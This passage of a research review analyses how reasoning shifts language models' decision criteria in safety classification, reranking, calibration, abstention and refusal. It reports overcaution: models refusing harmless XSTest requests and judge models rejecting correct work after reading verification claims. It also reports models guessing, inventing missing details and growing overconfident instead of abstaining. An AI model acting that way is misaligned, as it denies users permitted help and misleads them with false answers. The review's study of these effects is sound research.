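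The researchers write that finer labels did not narrow the gap, but it narrowed in all six comparisons on DL19 and DL20, a similar test set. After reinforcement learning, the 14-billion-parameter model trailed the direct model by only 0.3 points on DL19. That difference is too small to interpret, since DL19 has just 43 queries and training the direct model with different random seeds gave results with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. However, the direct model received no reinforcement learning, which might have improved it too. The gap persisted in these experiments, but they don't establish that it is permanent.

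### Does the second label copy the first?

Chen, Liu and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of the rationale, the text that explains the verdict. They trained Qwen3-8B to write a label, then a rationale, then the label again. The two labels always matched, but their probabilities could differ, so the researchers ranked the passages twice, once by each label's probability.

| Label used for ranking | DL19 | DL20 | BRIGHT |
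|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rationale | 72.7 | 69.2 | 22.0 |
| After the rationale | 68.2 | 66.0 | 19.5 |

They conclude that the ranking signal weakens when it passes through the rationale. But the second label also comes after the first, and the two always match, so the model can predict the second by copying the first. The second label's probability would then reflect the model's confidence in the copy, and could be close to 1 even for a passage the model had barely labeled relevant.

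An experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning* suggests that copying is a serious possibility. The researchers had a model reason through and answer 200 visual mathematics problems, then do so again with its earlier attempt at each problem still in its context. From the second round onwards, the model was almost certain of its answers but no more accurate.

Replacing the rationale between the two labels with irrelevant text of the same length would test for copying. If the second label still ranked passages worse, the rationale would not be the cause. Hiding the first label from the model before it scores the second would be another test. The main comparison avoids this problem because an ordinary reasoning reranker has no earlier label to copy. On DL19, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning reranker scored 66.4 and the direct one scored 71.2. The gap is therefore real, but the two-label experiment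 does not show what causes it.

### Is text a lossy channel?

Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning pushes scores to the extremes because it is written as text. Before a model writes anything, its internal state can represent fine gradations of relevance. Some of those gradations are lost in a chain of thought, which is a sequence of words from a fixed vocabulary. The loss matters more for a reranker, which has to order passages that are nearly equal, than for a classifier, which only has to place each passage on one side of a threshold.

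The argument borrows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If *R* is the true relevance, *h* the model's internal state and *t* the chain, and if the scorer sees nothing but the chain, then

I(R; t) ≤ I(R; h)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about the other. Summarizing the state in words can't add information about relevance and may lose some.

But the scorer does see more than the chain. It can still read the query and the passage, which together make up the input *x*, and for an input plus a chain the inequality points the other way:

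I(R; x, t) ≥ I(R; x)

An ideal reader could ignore an unhelpful chain of thought, so seeing one would never make its performance worse. The theorem therefore does not explain why real models do worse. Chen, Liu and colleagues call their account heuristic and acknowledge that a scorer with freer access to the model's internal states might change the result.

More likely, models learn to rely on the chain and stop using the input. In the training data based on DeepSeek-R1, each label was R1's conclusion from its chain. A model can predict these labels almost perfectly from the last sentence of the reasoning, so training does little to teach it to use the passage. The masking experiment fits this explanation, because when the researchers masked the answer stated in the chain, the same model's scores again separated right answers from wrong ones. The information it needed was therefore still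 available.

*Re³Rank* (2026) is a counterexample with a different design. It ranks a list of passages with a separately trained scorer that takes the reasoning chain as part of its input. Replacing the chain with the question lowered performance by 1.43 points, and replacing it with the question repeated to the same length lowered performance by 1.13 points. The scorer was trained with chains, so removing them may have put it at a disadvantage. Still, reasoning text can evidently improve a ranking when the score does not come from a verdict at the end of the chain.

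### Are reasoning models overconfident?

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect. Studies disagree about how well calibrated reasoning models are, although polarised scores with many errors near 1 seem to imply poor calibration.

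*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) tested six reasoning models on six datasets and found them better calibrated than their conventional counterparts in 33 of 36 cases. Calibration improved as the chain of thought went on, and worsened when Yoon and colleagues removed behaviours such as exploring alternatives and backtracking. By contrast, *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang et al., 2025) reported that reasoning models are often overconfident and that deeper reasoning sometimes makes this worse. Zeng et al. (2025) found that small reasoning models were less able to recognize the limits of their knowledge.

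Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure confidence. Yoon and colleagues asked models to state it in words, whereas the polarisation in safety classifiers concerns token scores. *The Cost of Reasoning* compares three measures on the same questions, using four models and four datasets:

| Measure of confidence | Calibration better with reasoning | Calibration worse with reasoning |
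|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Model asked whether its answer is correct | 10 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Reasoning made token scores, which depend on the text just before the answer, less reliable. It always improved the measure based on agreement between samples, which captures uncertainty about which chain of thought the model will produce. These models answer questions about images, so the pattern may not carry over exactly to text classifiers. Reasoning doesn't always harm token scores, either. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) cites earlier work in which it improved their calibration.

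When a model states its confidence also matters. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) points out that before reasoning, a model can only estimate its chance of solving the question, while afterwards it can judge the answer it has produced. The researchers trained models to give both estimates, using the share of all attempts at a question that succeeded for the estimate before reasoning, and whether that one attempt succeeded for the estimate after. On a set of mathematics problems, this cut the expected calibration error of a 7-billion-parameter model by 52.5% compared with the best method that used a single estimate. Overconfidence after reasoning is therefore at least partly a result of training.

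Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, also attribute overconfidence to the length of the chain, but their evidence is weak. They propose that the first few words of a chain lock the model into a hypothesis, and that the rest of the chain adds confidence without making the hypothesis more likely to be true. They tested one small model at several reasoning budgets on 47 trick questions. Its ECE fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy reasoning, the opposite of what they predicted for long chains. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget, which contradicts the ECE figures because ECE can never be smaller than that difference.

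Better calibration would not necessarily restore recall. In the toy example, the model with thinking on gives 100 cases scores close to 1, and 85 of them are positive. Changing all of these scores to 0.85 would make the model perfectly calibrated in that range, but the operator could not flag any of the cases within the 1% limit because they would be tied, much as happens when confidence is stated in words. A correction that lowered the scores but kept their order would leave recall at 30%, because the same 15 negatives would still rank above the same 55 positives.

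## Does reasoning make a classifier more reluctant to say yes?

Recall at 1% FPR is a poor measure of reluctance, because researchers adjust the threshold so that the false positive rate is the same with and without reasoning. Most people who use a language model as a classifier take its answer without adjusting a threshold, so a change in how readily it says yes directly affects recall.

At this default, the evidence is mixed. When researchers asked conventional models to reason before judging whether a text was toxic, the models labeled fewer texts toxic and recall fell. In a test where models decided whether to use a tool, thinking made several of them more likely to answer yes.

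### One classifier on different test sets

With thinking on, the safety classifier that Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B caught 76.9% of unsafe texts at its default threshold and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. These averages correspond to a d′ of 1.76 and a c of 0.14, which is a slight reluctance to answer "unsafe". The results vary widely between test sets, as these five show:

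| Test set, thinking on | Recall | FPR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest (responses) | 55.0% | 9.3% | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| SafeRLHF | 52.7% | 23.8% | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| ToxicChat | 88.4% | 6.7% | 2.69 | 0.15 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 95.2% | 24.8% | 2.35 | −0.49 |
| HarmBench | 89.0% | 44.1% | 1.37 | −0.54 |

The same classifier at the same threshold looks reluctant to say yes on WildGuardTest and too quick to say yes on HarmBench. When the harm in a dataset is subtle, unsafe texts score lower, so the same threshold gives a higher c. A positive c in a reasoning model therefore doesn't show that reasoning made it reluctant. Testing that requires comparing c on the same texts with thinking on and off.

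The published figures allow a rough comparison on OpenAI Moderation, where 0.5 was a poor threshold for the classifier with thinking off. In that mode, its accuracy was 66.6% and its area under the ROC curve 0.950, and the results with thinking on imply that about 31% of the texts are unsafe. If the scores form two bell curves of equal width, these figures correspond to the following rates:

| OpenAI Moderation | Recall | FPR | d′ | c |
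|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off (estimated) | 99% | 48% | 2.33 | −1.11 |
| Thinking on | 95.2% | 24.8% | 2.35 | −0.49 |

Even without assuming bell curves, that accuracy and area imply an FPR of at least 43%, unless the classifier caught fewer than 4% of the unsafe texts. Thinking therefore roughly halved the false alarms on this set. According to the estimate, almost all of that reduction came from a higher criterion, which also lowered recall by about four points. The classifier became more reluctant to answer "unsafe" but did not develop a conservative bias, because it had been far too ready to give that answer before and was still on the liberal side afterwards.

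### Chain-of-thought prompts and toxicity

In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) asked four conventional models whether each of 982 texts, some from social media and some written by GPT-3, was toxic. One prompt asked only for the label, and the other asked for a chain of thought before the label. "Yes" means "toxic", and recall is the share of toxic texts caught, not an average over both classes. The FPR, d′ and c in the table were calculated from the study's precision and recall and the share of texts that were toxic (47%). Each cell gives the result without a chain of thought, then with one.

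| Model | Recall | FPR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% → 71% | 33% → 24% | 1.48 → 1.27 | −0.29 → 0.08 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83% → 67% | 29% → 22% | 1.51 → 1.20 | −0.20 → 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86% → 75% | 32% → 26% | 1.56 → 1.31 | −0.30 → −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% → 84% | 41% → 37% | 1.41 → 1.32 | −0.47 → −0.33 |

Recall and FPR fell together in all four models, as they do when a criterion rises. GPT-4o missed about 70 of the 465 toxic texts without a chain of thought and about 135 with one. A change in criterion alone would have raised the misses to about 120, so most of the additional misses came from reluctance. d′ also appears to have fallen in all four models, but this is less certain because the published figures have only two decimals and the test set is small.

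The apparent reluctance could also be a disagreement about what counts as toxic. Agreement among the students who labelled the texts was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reasoning model may adopt a narrower definition than the majority of these students used, in which case any text that meets their definition but not the model's counts as a miss.

Models trained to reason did not show the same loss. Two Llama models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had recalls of 84% and 90%, compared with 86% and 88% for the conventional Llama models of the same sizes. OpenAI's o4-mini also reached 90%, with a precision of 71%. The reasoning models were also trained differently from the conventional ones, so the similar recalls don't prove that reasoning had no effect.

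The same problem arises when a reasoning model's recall is low. Suppose a model screening abstracts for a medical review finds 70% of the relevant studies. Reasoning may have made it too strict, the inclusion criteria may be vague, or the model might have found only 65% without reasoning. We can distinguish these possibilities only by also running the model with thinking off.

### A lower F1 with an unknown cause

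*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* compares models with thinking on and off but reports only F1 for the comparison, which was lower with thinking on for every model tested. The test set contains 159 attacks (attempts to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules) and 770 harmless prompts from users of public-service chatbots in Singapore.

Either missed attacks or false alarms could have lowered the scores. With thinking off, GPT-5.1 caught 125 attacks and raised three false alarms, for a recall of 78.6% and a precision of 97.7%. With thinking on, either five more missed attacks or six more false alarms would have lowered its F1 from 0.87 to 0.85. Without precision and recall for each mode, the lower scores are not evidence of reluctance.

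Even with thinking off, the prompt in this study required the model to write a draft classification, argue against it, and only then give a verdict. With thinking on, the model first reasoned internally, with a budget of 1,024 tokens for Gemini and Claude models and a low effort setting for GPT models. The study therefore compares some written reasoning with more of it. The researchers' explanation is that further reasoning can add needless complexity when the instructions are already explicit.

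### Thinking and the decision to act

The best evidence that thinking can lower the criterion comes from Dong and colleagues, who built a test called FLIPACT to measure it. Each of the 1,880 questions is about whether using a tool is wise in a given physical situation, with "yes" meaning "act". For example, using a humidifier is wise in a very dry room but unwise in a dangerously wet one.

A rule calculates how strongly the evidence favours acting. It represents the state of the room as a whole number *v*, with 0 as the goal, and the effect of the tool as a change *m*. The evidence score is the distance by which the tool brings the room closer to the goal:

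ΔU = |v| − |v + m|

A very dry room has a *v* of −2. A humidifier that adds 2 brings it to 0, so ΔU is +2 and the right answer is yes. A dehumidifier that removes 3 brings it to −5, so ΔU is −3 and the right answer is no. Dong and colleagues then fit a curve to each model's answers:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ΔU − τ)))

The slope *a* measures how closely the model's answers follow the evidence and corresponds to d′. The crossing point τ is the score at which the model answers yes half the time and corresponds to c. Ideally, τ is near 0. A positive τ means the model is biased against acting.

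They ran 14 models with reasoning off and on. These seven had a usable τ in both modes:

| Model | a, off | a, on | τ, off | τ, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.56 | 0.66 | 2.87 | 1.91 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.44 | 0.53 | 2.78 | 1.69 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 0.30 | 0.37 | 2.59 | 2.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.66 | 0.61 | 2.86 | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 | 0.51 | 2.36 | 2.07 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.57 | 0.53 | 2.67 | 1.57 |
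| Qwen3-32B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.40 |

Thinking moved τ significantly towards yes in four of the seven models (Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B). It made little difference to Granite, and Qwen3-32B, the only model close to neutral with reasoning off, became slightly more reluctant to say yes. Ten of the 14 models had a usable slope in both modes, and among these, discrimination improved significantly only in the four with 4 billion parameters or fewer. The largest gain was in Qwen3-1.7B, whose answers hardly depended on the evidence with reasoning off (a slope of 0.04). Thinking raised its slope to 0.42.

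On the fitted curve for Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning raises the share of yes answers from 41% to 56% when ΔU is +2, and from 7% to 13% when it is −2. If these are the hit and false-alarm rates, sensitivity (d′) stays at about 1.27 while the criterion (c) falls from 0.88 to 0.49, which means the model says yes more readily. One question paired a rivet gun with a very loose joint that was coming apart. The model said no with reasoning off and yes with reasoning on, calling riveting a standard repair. When the joint was jammed and over-tightened instead, it said no both times.

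The size of these shifts in τ needs careful interpretation, because τ behaves like c divided by d′ and can fall when a model merely gets better at telling the cases apart. This may account for part of the change in Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B, whose slopes rose, but not in Qwen3.5-9B or Qwen3.5-27B, whose slopes did not. Models also respond to whether the evidence is positive or negative but hardly to its strength, so a smooth curve describes their answers only roughly. Dong and colleagues therefore use τ for its sign and to rank models.

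FLIPACT also shows that a reasoning model's results can be misleading without testing the same model with reasoning off. It tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b only with reasoning on and found a τ of 1.73, meaning the model was reluctant to act. But 18 of the 21 models whose τ it could measure well with reasoning off were reluctant too.

### Finding inventions and errors

Thinking can also make models more likely to report an error. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can spot false statements in encyclopedia-style texts. Models could answer "hallucinated", "not hallucinated" or "uncertain". On descriptions of nonexistent people, places and things, five Qwen3 models had higher average recall with thinking on and answered "uncertain" less often.

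This part of the benchmark can't show whether the models became better at detecting invented entities. Every entity in it is invented, so there are no false alarms to count, and a model that always answered "hallucinated" would score 100%. An "uncertain" answer counts as half a hit. A model that labels 50 of 100 descriptions "hallucinated" and the other 50 "uncertain" therefore has a recall of 75%, and it could reach 100% just by changing its "uncertain" answers to "hallucinated". Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled 93.2% of the English descriptions "uncertain" and the other 6.8% "hallucinated", so its recall was only 53.4% even though it never labeled an invented entity real.

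Another part of the benchmark gives better evidence that thinking helped. It mixes accurate passages with passages containing errors inserted by the researchers, and it penalizes models for marking errors in the accurate ones. With thinking on, the Qwen3 models located the errors more accurately and corrected them more often. Qiu and colleagues describe one case in which the chain of thought included the fact that Samsung televisions run Tizen, not webOS, which led the model to catch an error it had missed. In another, the model confirmed the director of a film and withdrew a false alarm, which a greater willingness to flag errors would not explain on its own.

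In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models step-by-step solutions to scientific and logical problems and asked them to find the first wrong step, if there was one. Their score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones, averaged over nine fields. Thinking raised the score of all seven models tested, including GPT-5.5 (from 50.1 to 58.9), Qwen3-32B (from 36.7 to 45.4) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (from 63.8 to 64.4).

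A harmonic mean depends mostly on the lower of its two components. Sun and colleagues report that models were generally much less accurate on flawed solutions than on correct ones, which they interpret as a conservative tendency to overlook errors. However, part of the gap arises because a model has to name the exact step in a flawed solution but only has to answer "none" for a correct one. If thinking had mainly made models more reluctant to report errors, accuracy on flawed solutions would have fallen further, lowering the score. For example, if it fell from 40% to 30% while accuracy on correct solutions rose from 80% to 90%, the score would drop from 53 to 45. The higher scores are therefore evidence against a general increase in reluctance.

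Thinking did lower some scores in individual fields. On abductive problems, which require working back from an outcome to its cause, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 19.0 to 5.8, and the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions also did worse. A score of 5.8 is possible only if a model is right on fewer than 6% of either the flawed or the correct solutions, but the score alone doesn't show which.

### A preference for the word "No"

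A model may answer "No" because it requires strong evidence before acting or because it is biased towards the word itself. To separate the two explanations, Dong and colleagues reversed the FLIPACT question for 16 models with reasoning off. They asked, for example, whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant "act". A model that requires strong evidence should be reluctant to act under both wordings, while one biased towards "No" should act too rarely under the original wording and too often under the reversed one.

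If τ_d is the true threshold for acting and *b* the preference for "No", then

τ (original question) = τ_d + b

τ (reversed question) = τ_d − b

Half the sum of the two results gives the threshold for acting (τ_d), and half the difference gives the preference for answering "No" (*b*). In this experiment, Qwen3.5-27B had a τ of 3.07 on the original question, with a *b* of 3.24 and a τ_d of −0.17. Its apparent caution about acting was therefore entirely a preference for answering "No". The same was true of Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-4-32B.

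The other 12 models remained reluctant to act after this correction. Microsoft's phi-4 and three Gemma models leaned slightly towards "Yes". When asked whether using the tool was unwise or a mistake, they answered "Yes" to at least three-quarters of the questions. A preference for "No" therefore explains some models' behaviour but not reluctance in general. Another model, JEV, was also reluctant to act, although it returns a probability and has no answer word to prefer.

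Thinking significantly lowered τ in four models, including all three Qwen3.5 models in the reversed-question experiment. Since the reluctance of those three came from the word "No", thinking may have made them less prone to answer "No" without making them any more willing to act. If so, they should also answer "No" less often to the reversed question when thinking is on. Dong and colleagues reversed the question only with thinking off, so this remains untested.

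### The burden of verification

A chain of thought can also make a model require more evidence before it says yes. Instead of relying on an overall impression, as a model that answers immediately does, a model that reasons may list what would have to be true, check each item, and treat any it cannot confirm as false. The more items it lists, the more could remain unconfirmed.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in models that check another model's work. They gave five judge models 19 tasks built from restaurant reviews. In one task, a user wants an affordable French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. An assistant recommends one, and the judge accepts or rejects it. Half of the recommendations were correct, and half broke exactly one of the user's requirements. When a recommendation broke a requirement, the judge was always given the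 review that revealed the problem.

The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews the same and varied the assistant's account of its work. The judge saw no account, a four-step summary, a detailed walk through each requirement, or that walk plus a claim to have double-checked one requirement. In some runs a label on each review named its restaurant, and in others the judge could not tell which restaurant a review was about. The table shows how often three judges rejected correct recommendations:

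| Judge | Unlabelled reviews, no account | Unlabelled reviews, fullest account | Labelled reviews, no account | Labelled reviews, fullest account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The judges caught nearly all the bad recommendations under every condition, but the fuller accounts made these three judges more likely to reject good work. Two Claude Opus models changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% with unlabelled reviews, and neither trend was statistically significant. But each percentage is based on only 57 judgments, and the margins of error do not rule out a moderate effect.

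Chen, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the criterion moved while d′ stayed roughly the same. The shift in criterion is more secure than the stability of d′, because the judges caught almost every bad recommendation, and d′ then depends on a handful of cases. With unlabelled reviews and no account, the five judges together missed four of 285 bad recommendations, and with the detailed account they missed none. Their joint d′ was 2.4 without the account and 2.7 with it. If they had missed the same four both times, d′ with the account would have been 1.9, which would look like a clear loss of discrimination.

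The reasons the judges gave support a burden of verification. When the reviews had no labels, judges cited the difficulty of telling which restaurant a review described in about 60% of false rejections. Adding labels eliminated that complaint. In about half of the remaining false rejections, the judges' reason was that no review confirmed one of the requirements. With labelled reviews, Qwen3-Next-80B gave this reason 3 times with no account and 15 times with the fullest account, based on classifications by one of the two models that classified the reasons. The judges' explanations may not reflect what drove their decisions.

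The researchers attribute the effect to the accounts' claims of verification, not their length. They point out that the longest account did not produce the most rejections, and that labelling the reviews made a large difference without changing the account. Neither point rules out length as a cause. Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 98% of correct recommendations after the detailed account and 96% after the longest, so its rejection rate had almost no room to rise. The labelling result shows that the display of evidence matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of claiming verification. A test with an equally long account that claimed no checks would separate them.

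The judges in this experiment read the accounts but did not write them. They were also told to act as independent reviewers of an assistant that was sometimes wrong. A model may be more likely to accept checks it carried out itself. The experiment therefore shows that a burden of verification can shift a criterion, but not that a model's own chain of thought creates such a burden.

If reasoning makes a model reject claims it can't confirm, the effect on recall should depend on what counts as a "yes". For the suspicious judges, "yes" meant that the work was flawed, so rejecting work gave them high recall and many false alarms. The same pattern fits the Qwen3 models that stopped answering "uncertain" and labeled invented entities as hallucinated, because nothing they knew confirmed that the entities existed. A toxicity classifier has to confirm that a text is toxic before saying "yes", so the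 same habit would lower its recall, and recall did fall in the study by Atil and colleagues.

The results on tool use fit this account less well. Judging whether a tool is a wise choice also requires confirmation, yet thinking made several models more willing to say yes, possibly because they could find that confirmation in their existing knowledge, as with the rivet gun. If so, reasoning may raise the criterion for saying yes when the deciding evidence is missing or ambiguous, and lower it when the model can supply the evidence itself. No experiment has tested this directly.

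Replacing "Yes" and "No" with arbitrary symbols, and swapping their meanings halfway through the test, would remove a model's preference for the word "No" but not its tendency to deny whatever it can't confirm. Running the test with thinking off and on would show which of the two a chain of thought changes. Reversing the question would not be enough, because a model with either bias would answer "No" both when asked whether a message is harmful and when asked whether it is harmless.

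## Does longer thinking make models refuse, abstain or put off acting?

Answering no is only one way for a model to be cautious. It can also abstain (say that it doesn't know the answer), refuse a request, or keep planning when it should be trying something out. Each of these can be a mistake, and so can its opposite:

| Behaviour | Too cautious | Not cautious enough |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining | Declines a question it could have answered correctly | Guesses and gets it wrong |
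| Refusing | Turns down a harmless request | Helps with a harmful one |
| Putting off action | Keeps planning instead of testing its ideas | Acts before it has the information it needs |

Longer thinking does not reliably make models more likely to refuse, abstain or put off acting. On factual questions, it led more models to guess than to abstain. Reasoning before answering reduced false refusals in one study and made little difference in another. In a study of software engineering, OpenAI's o1 relied slightly less on untested plans at high reasoning effort than at low effort, and it solved more problems.

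### Longer thinking and guessing

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, without access to outside sources. They told most of the models to answer only if sure and otherwise say they didn't know. They varied the amount of thinking through effort settings, token budgets or, for some open models, by adding "Wait" whenever the model would have stopped thinking. They graded each response as right, wrong or an abstention.

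Longer thinking rarely made the models more accurate. o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest effort setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. The Gemini 2.5 models improved, but mainly because their smallest thinking budgets had cut them off before they finished reasoning.

The share of wrong answers changed much more. These are the changes on SimpleQA, one of the three test sets, as thinking increased:

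| Model | Change in wrong answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | more than +15 |
| o3-mini | +12 |
| GPT-5 | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | more than +5 |
| Grok-3 mini | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | more than −12 |

The other seven models showed no consistent trend.

Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions add up to 100%, so when wrong answers rise while accuracy stays about the same, abstentions must fall. Indeed, 95.0% of the new wrong answers gpt-oss-20b gave at higher effort were to questions it had declined at lower effort.

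The decreases in wrong answers also came mostly from abstaining rather than from knowing more. Of the questions that Grok-3 mini got wrong only when it thought less, it abstained on 93.1% and answered 6.9% correctly when it thought more. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B abstained on 88.8% of such questions.

How often a model abstains also depends on the prompt. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on more than 80% of questions when told to answer only if sure, so Zhao and colleagues left that instruction out of their prompts. The size of GPT-5 mini's increase is therefore not directly comparable with the other models' increases.

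### Confirmation bias in the chain of thought

A model may answer more questions because it needs less confidence to answer, or because thinking has made it more confident. The chains of thought that Zhao and colleagues examined suggest the second. In one case, gpt-oss-20b had to recall when a researcher received recognition from AAAI, an association for AI research. At low effort, it considered a few possibilities and abstained. At high effort, it started with "maybe in 2005", then mentioned the researcher's CV and a list on the association's website, although it could consult neither. It later wrote "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong.

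Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for support for what they already believe. The model makes a guess, invents details that fit it, and then treats those details as evidence.

They also measured how far into the chain the wrong final answer first appeared. On SimpleQA, it appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. They conclude that wrong answers appear earlier when the model thinks for longer. But gpt-oss-20b's chains on SimpleQA were more than eight times as long at high effort. If a low-effort chain has 100 tokens and a high-effort chain has 800, the wrong answer would first appear at about token 46 at low effort and token 138 at high effort, which is later and leaves much more reasoning after it.

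That longer stretch gives the model more room to convince itself that a guess is right, and the wrong answers did recur more often in longer chains. However, this analysis covers only wrong answers. If right answers also appear early and recur often, the pattern would reflect how models reason generally. *The Cost of Reasoning* provides better evidence of growing overconfidence, since it found that confidence in wrong answers rose about as fast as confidence in right ones.

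### Facts a model has stored but cannot state

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why thinking improves accuracy so little. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, don't follow from anything else. If the model never learned such a fact, thinking can't supply it. This sets an upper limit on accuracy, but a model may be well below that limit if it has stored facts it cannot readily state.

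*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested how often this happens, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. It counted a fact as stored if the model, without thinking, could either complete the original passage when cut off just before the fact or answer a question with that passage provided. It counted the fact as known only if the model could answer four questions without the passage. Two asked about the fact in the original direction (where did Oasis play first?) and two in reverse (which band first played at the Boardwalk?).

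GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking, leading models like these could not recall 25% to 33% of the facts. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. The gains were largest for obscure facts and reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, which a little more effort can bring back.

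The strict definition of knowing makes the gain look larger than it would on single questions. If a model passes each of a fact's four questions 85% of the time, independently, it passes all four for 52% of facts. If thinking raises the pass rate to 95%, it passes all four for 81%, so a 10-point gain on each question becomes a 29-point gain in known facts.

These results are compatible with the flat accuracy that Zhao and colleagues found, because Calderon and colleagues compare thinking on with thinking off, while Zhao and colleagues mostly compare longer thinking with shorter. Zhao and colleagues also note that turning thinking on can help even when extending it does not. A moderate amount of thinking may be enough to retrieve most of the facts a model can retrieve. Thinking beyond that may mainly affect whether the model guesses.

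Calderon and colleagues can't show whether thinking changes how readily a model abstains, because they exclude responses that don't attempt an answer from each question's score. Such responses were rare because the prompts asked for short answers and did not encourage abstention.

### Questions that have no answer

Abstaining is appropriate when a question cannot be answered definitively. If someone asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention its weight, the model should ask for the weight or point out that it is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that call for abstaining, including ones with false premises or missing information. "Yes" here means "abstain", so recall is the share of these questions on which the model abstains.

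Recall was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the conventional models they were built from. It fell even in mathematics and science, which reasoning training usually focuses on. When a problem lacked information, the reasoning models often invented it and solved the completed problem.

The researchers also varied how long the reasoning models thought. As s1.1-32B's thinking budget rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it answered more of the solvable problems correctly, but its abstention recall did not improve on one set of incomplete math problems and fell on another. A version of DeepSeek-R1 showed the same trend, while changing o1's effort setting gave mixed results.

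A model may fail to abstain because it doesn't detect that a question is unanswerable, or because it detects this and answers anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found signs of the second problem. Models expressed doubt more often in their chains of thought than in their final answers. A system prompt describing when to abstain also raised recall without much loss of precision, which would be hard to explain if the models could not distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models recognize internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to say so. In signal-detection terms, their criterion for abstaining is too high.

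Kirichenko and colleagues are less optimistic and argue that a better prompt does not fix an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. They suggest that the problem comes from training that rewards only verifiably correct answers, since a guess sometimes earns a reward and an abstention never does. Among models saved at successive stages of training, abstention got worse at the stage that used this kind of reward. If this explanation is right, the lower recall comes largely from how the models learned to handle uncertainty, and shortening the chain of thought would not restore it.

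The reasoning models in this comparison date from early 2025. Another model classified each response as an abstention or not, with 88% accuracy on a sample that people had checked, so the large average drop is more trustworthy than small differences between token budgets.

### Reasoning and false refusals

Models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes refuse harmless ones that sound similar, such as how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a running program). Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *THINK BEFORE REFUSAL*, asked five chat models to respond to such requests either directly or after thinking through the request step by step. These are the shares of harmless requests in the XSTest benchmark that the models refused:

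| Model | Direct response | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 52% | 46% |
| Gemma-7B | 48% | 32% |
| Llama-2-7B | 16% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 7% |

Reasoning made these models less inclined to refuse, but they complied with at most 2% of the harmful requests in either condition. Reasoning may have helped them tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may only have made them more willing to comply. Suppose a model refuses 99.9% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. If it raises its threshold for refusing until it refuses only 6% of harmless requests, it will still refuse 99.4% of harmful ones, assuming its harmfulness scores for the two kinds of request form bell curves of equal width. The study couldn't reveal such a small change, because it reports compliance to the nearest percentage point and its harmful requests were too easy for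 the models.

Si and colleagues then fine-tuned 15 base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, on 1,800 ordinary examples and 200 harmful requests. In one version, the response to each harmful request was a standard refusal. In the other, the response reflected on the request before refusing. Llama-2-70B answered 64% of XSTest's harmless requests after training on the standard refusals and 96% after training on responses with reflections written by GPT-4. It still complied with no more than 1% of harmful requests.

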